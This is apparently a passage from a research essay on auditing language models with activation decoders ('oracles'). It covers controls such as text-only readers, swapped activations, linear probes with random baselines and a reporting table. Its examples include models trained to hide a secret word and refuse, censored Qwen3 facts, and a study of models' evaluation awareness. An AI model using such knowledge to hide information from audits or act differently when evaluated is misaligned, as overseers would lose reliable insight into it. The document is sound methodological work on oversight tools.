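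But the oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen3, so its weights encode the same facts. An ordinary copy of Qwen3, given the conversation but no activations, did about as well on most of the prompts and gave more detail on Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. The oracle revealed censored information more readily without activations, and sometimes did better that way on Falun Gong and Tiananmen. Jakkli and colleagues conclude that oracle training had partly undone the model's censorship. Without these two controls, the oracle's answers would have looked like a successful audit. Three prompts are too few to measure how much of the censorship the training removed, and the test doesn't show that the activations lacked the facts.

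Testing for text inversion requires keeping the words fixed while changing the context, as in the missing-information test, and checking that the answers change in the right direction. Bersia and Gaintseva took Taboo models that had different secrets and prompted them to write the same kind of uninformative text. The ordinary oracle still often named the secrets of models that play the game openly, but it did worse on models trained to refuse.

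In such tests, a decoder might recognise the model instead of the word. Probes on the Taboo models' own activations may have done this, since they identified the secret word almost perfectly even when the prompts had nothing to do with the game. Testing on a model that wasn't used in training but hides one of the same words would show whether this is happening.

A text-only reader is a language model that answers the same questions from the conversation, without activations. It should be at least as capable as the decoder and receive all the text the target model had processed by that point. If it matches the decoder, the decoder may still be reading the activations, but the test can't show it. The two-stage system of Zhao and colleagues would be a good additional baseline, because its second model uses only text rebuilt from the activation. On questions about details of the original text,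 the system scored 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.47 for an activation oracle. Rebuilding the text is evidently enough to answer such questions, so a researcher can't use them to test whether a decoder reads anything else.

A linear probe tests whether the information was available to the decoder. If a probe succeeds on new cases where the decoder fails, the problem is in the decoder. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles trained on a narrow task could match linear probes but never clearly beat them, so the probe's performance is a reasonable target for a decoder.

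A probe's score also needs a baseline. In the evaluation-awareness study, the best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.661 just before the model began its reasoning. The baseline was 12 directions unrelated to evaluation, with layers chosen in the same way, and their 95th percentile was 0.692. The best probe's score could therefore be due to chance, so the study doesn't show whether the oracle missed information or there was none to find. All of the probes came from the model before it had learned to use the section sign. A probe trained on the sign would have been a better test of whether the information was present.

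### What to report

| Report | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| How the present and absent cases were matched | Success from an opening word, a topic or another accidental difference |
| AUC over both wordings and both option orders | A preference for "yes", for "no" or for one position |
| Hit rate, false-alarm rate, d′ and c, with the number of cases | Mistaking a badly placed threshold for missing information |
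| Interval from resampling whole items | False precision from many questions about few items |
| Matching rule or judge, fixed in advance and checked by hand | Success from lenient marking or extra attempts |
| Mentions of each answer when it is true and when it is false | Credit for default answers such as "book" |
| Bits gained over the same decoder without activations, and over the true shares | Unfair comparisons between forms of question, and credit for guessing |
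| Score with swapped activations | Answers that any activation would produce |
| Score on identical tokens from different contexts | Text inversion from the words being read |
| Score of a text-only reader | A claim that the test required activations when the text was enough |
| Score of a linear probe on new cases, with unrelated directions for comparison | Blaming the activations for a failure of the decoder |
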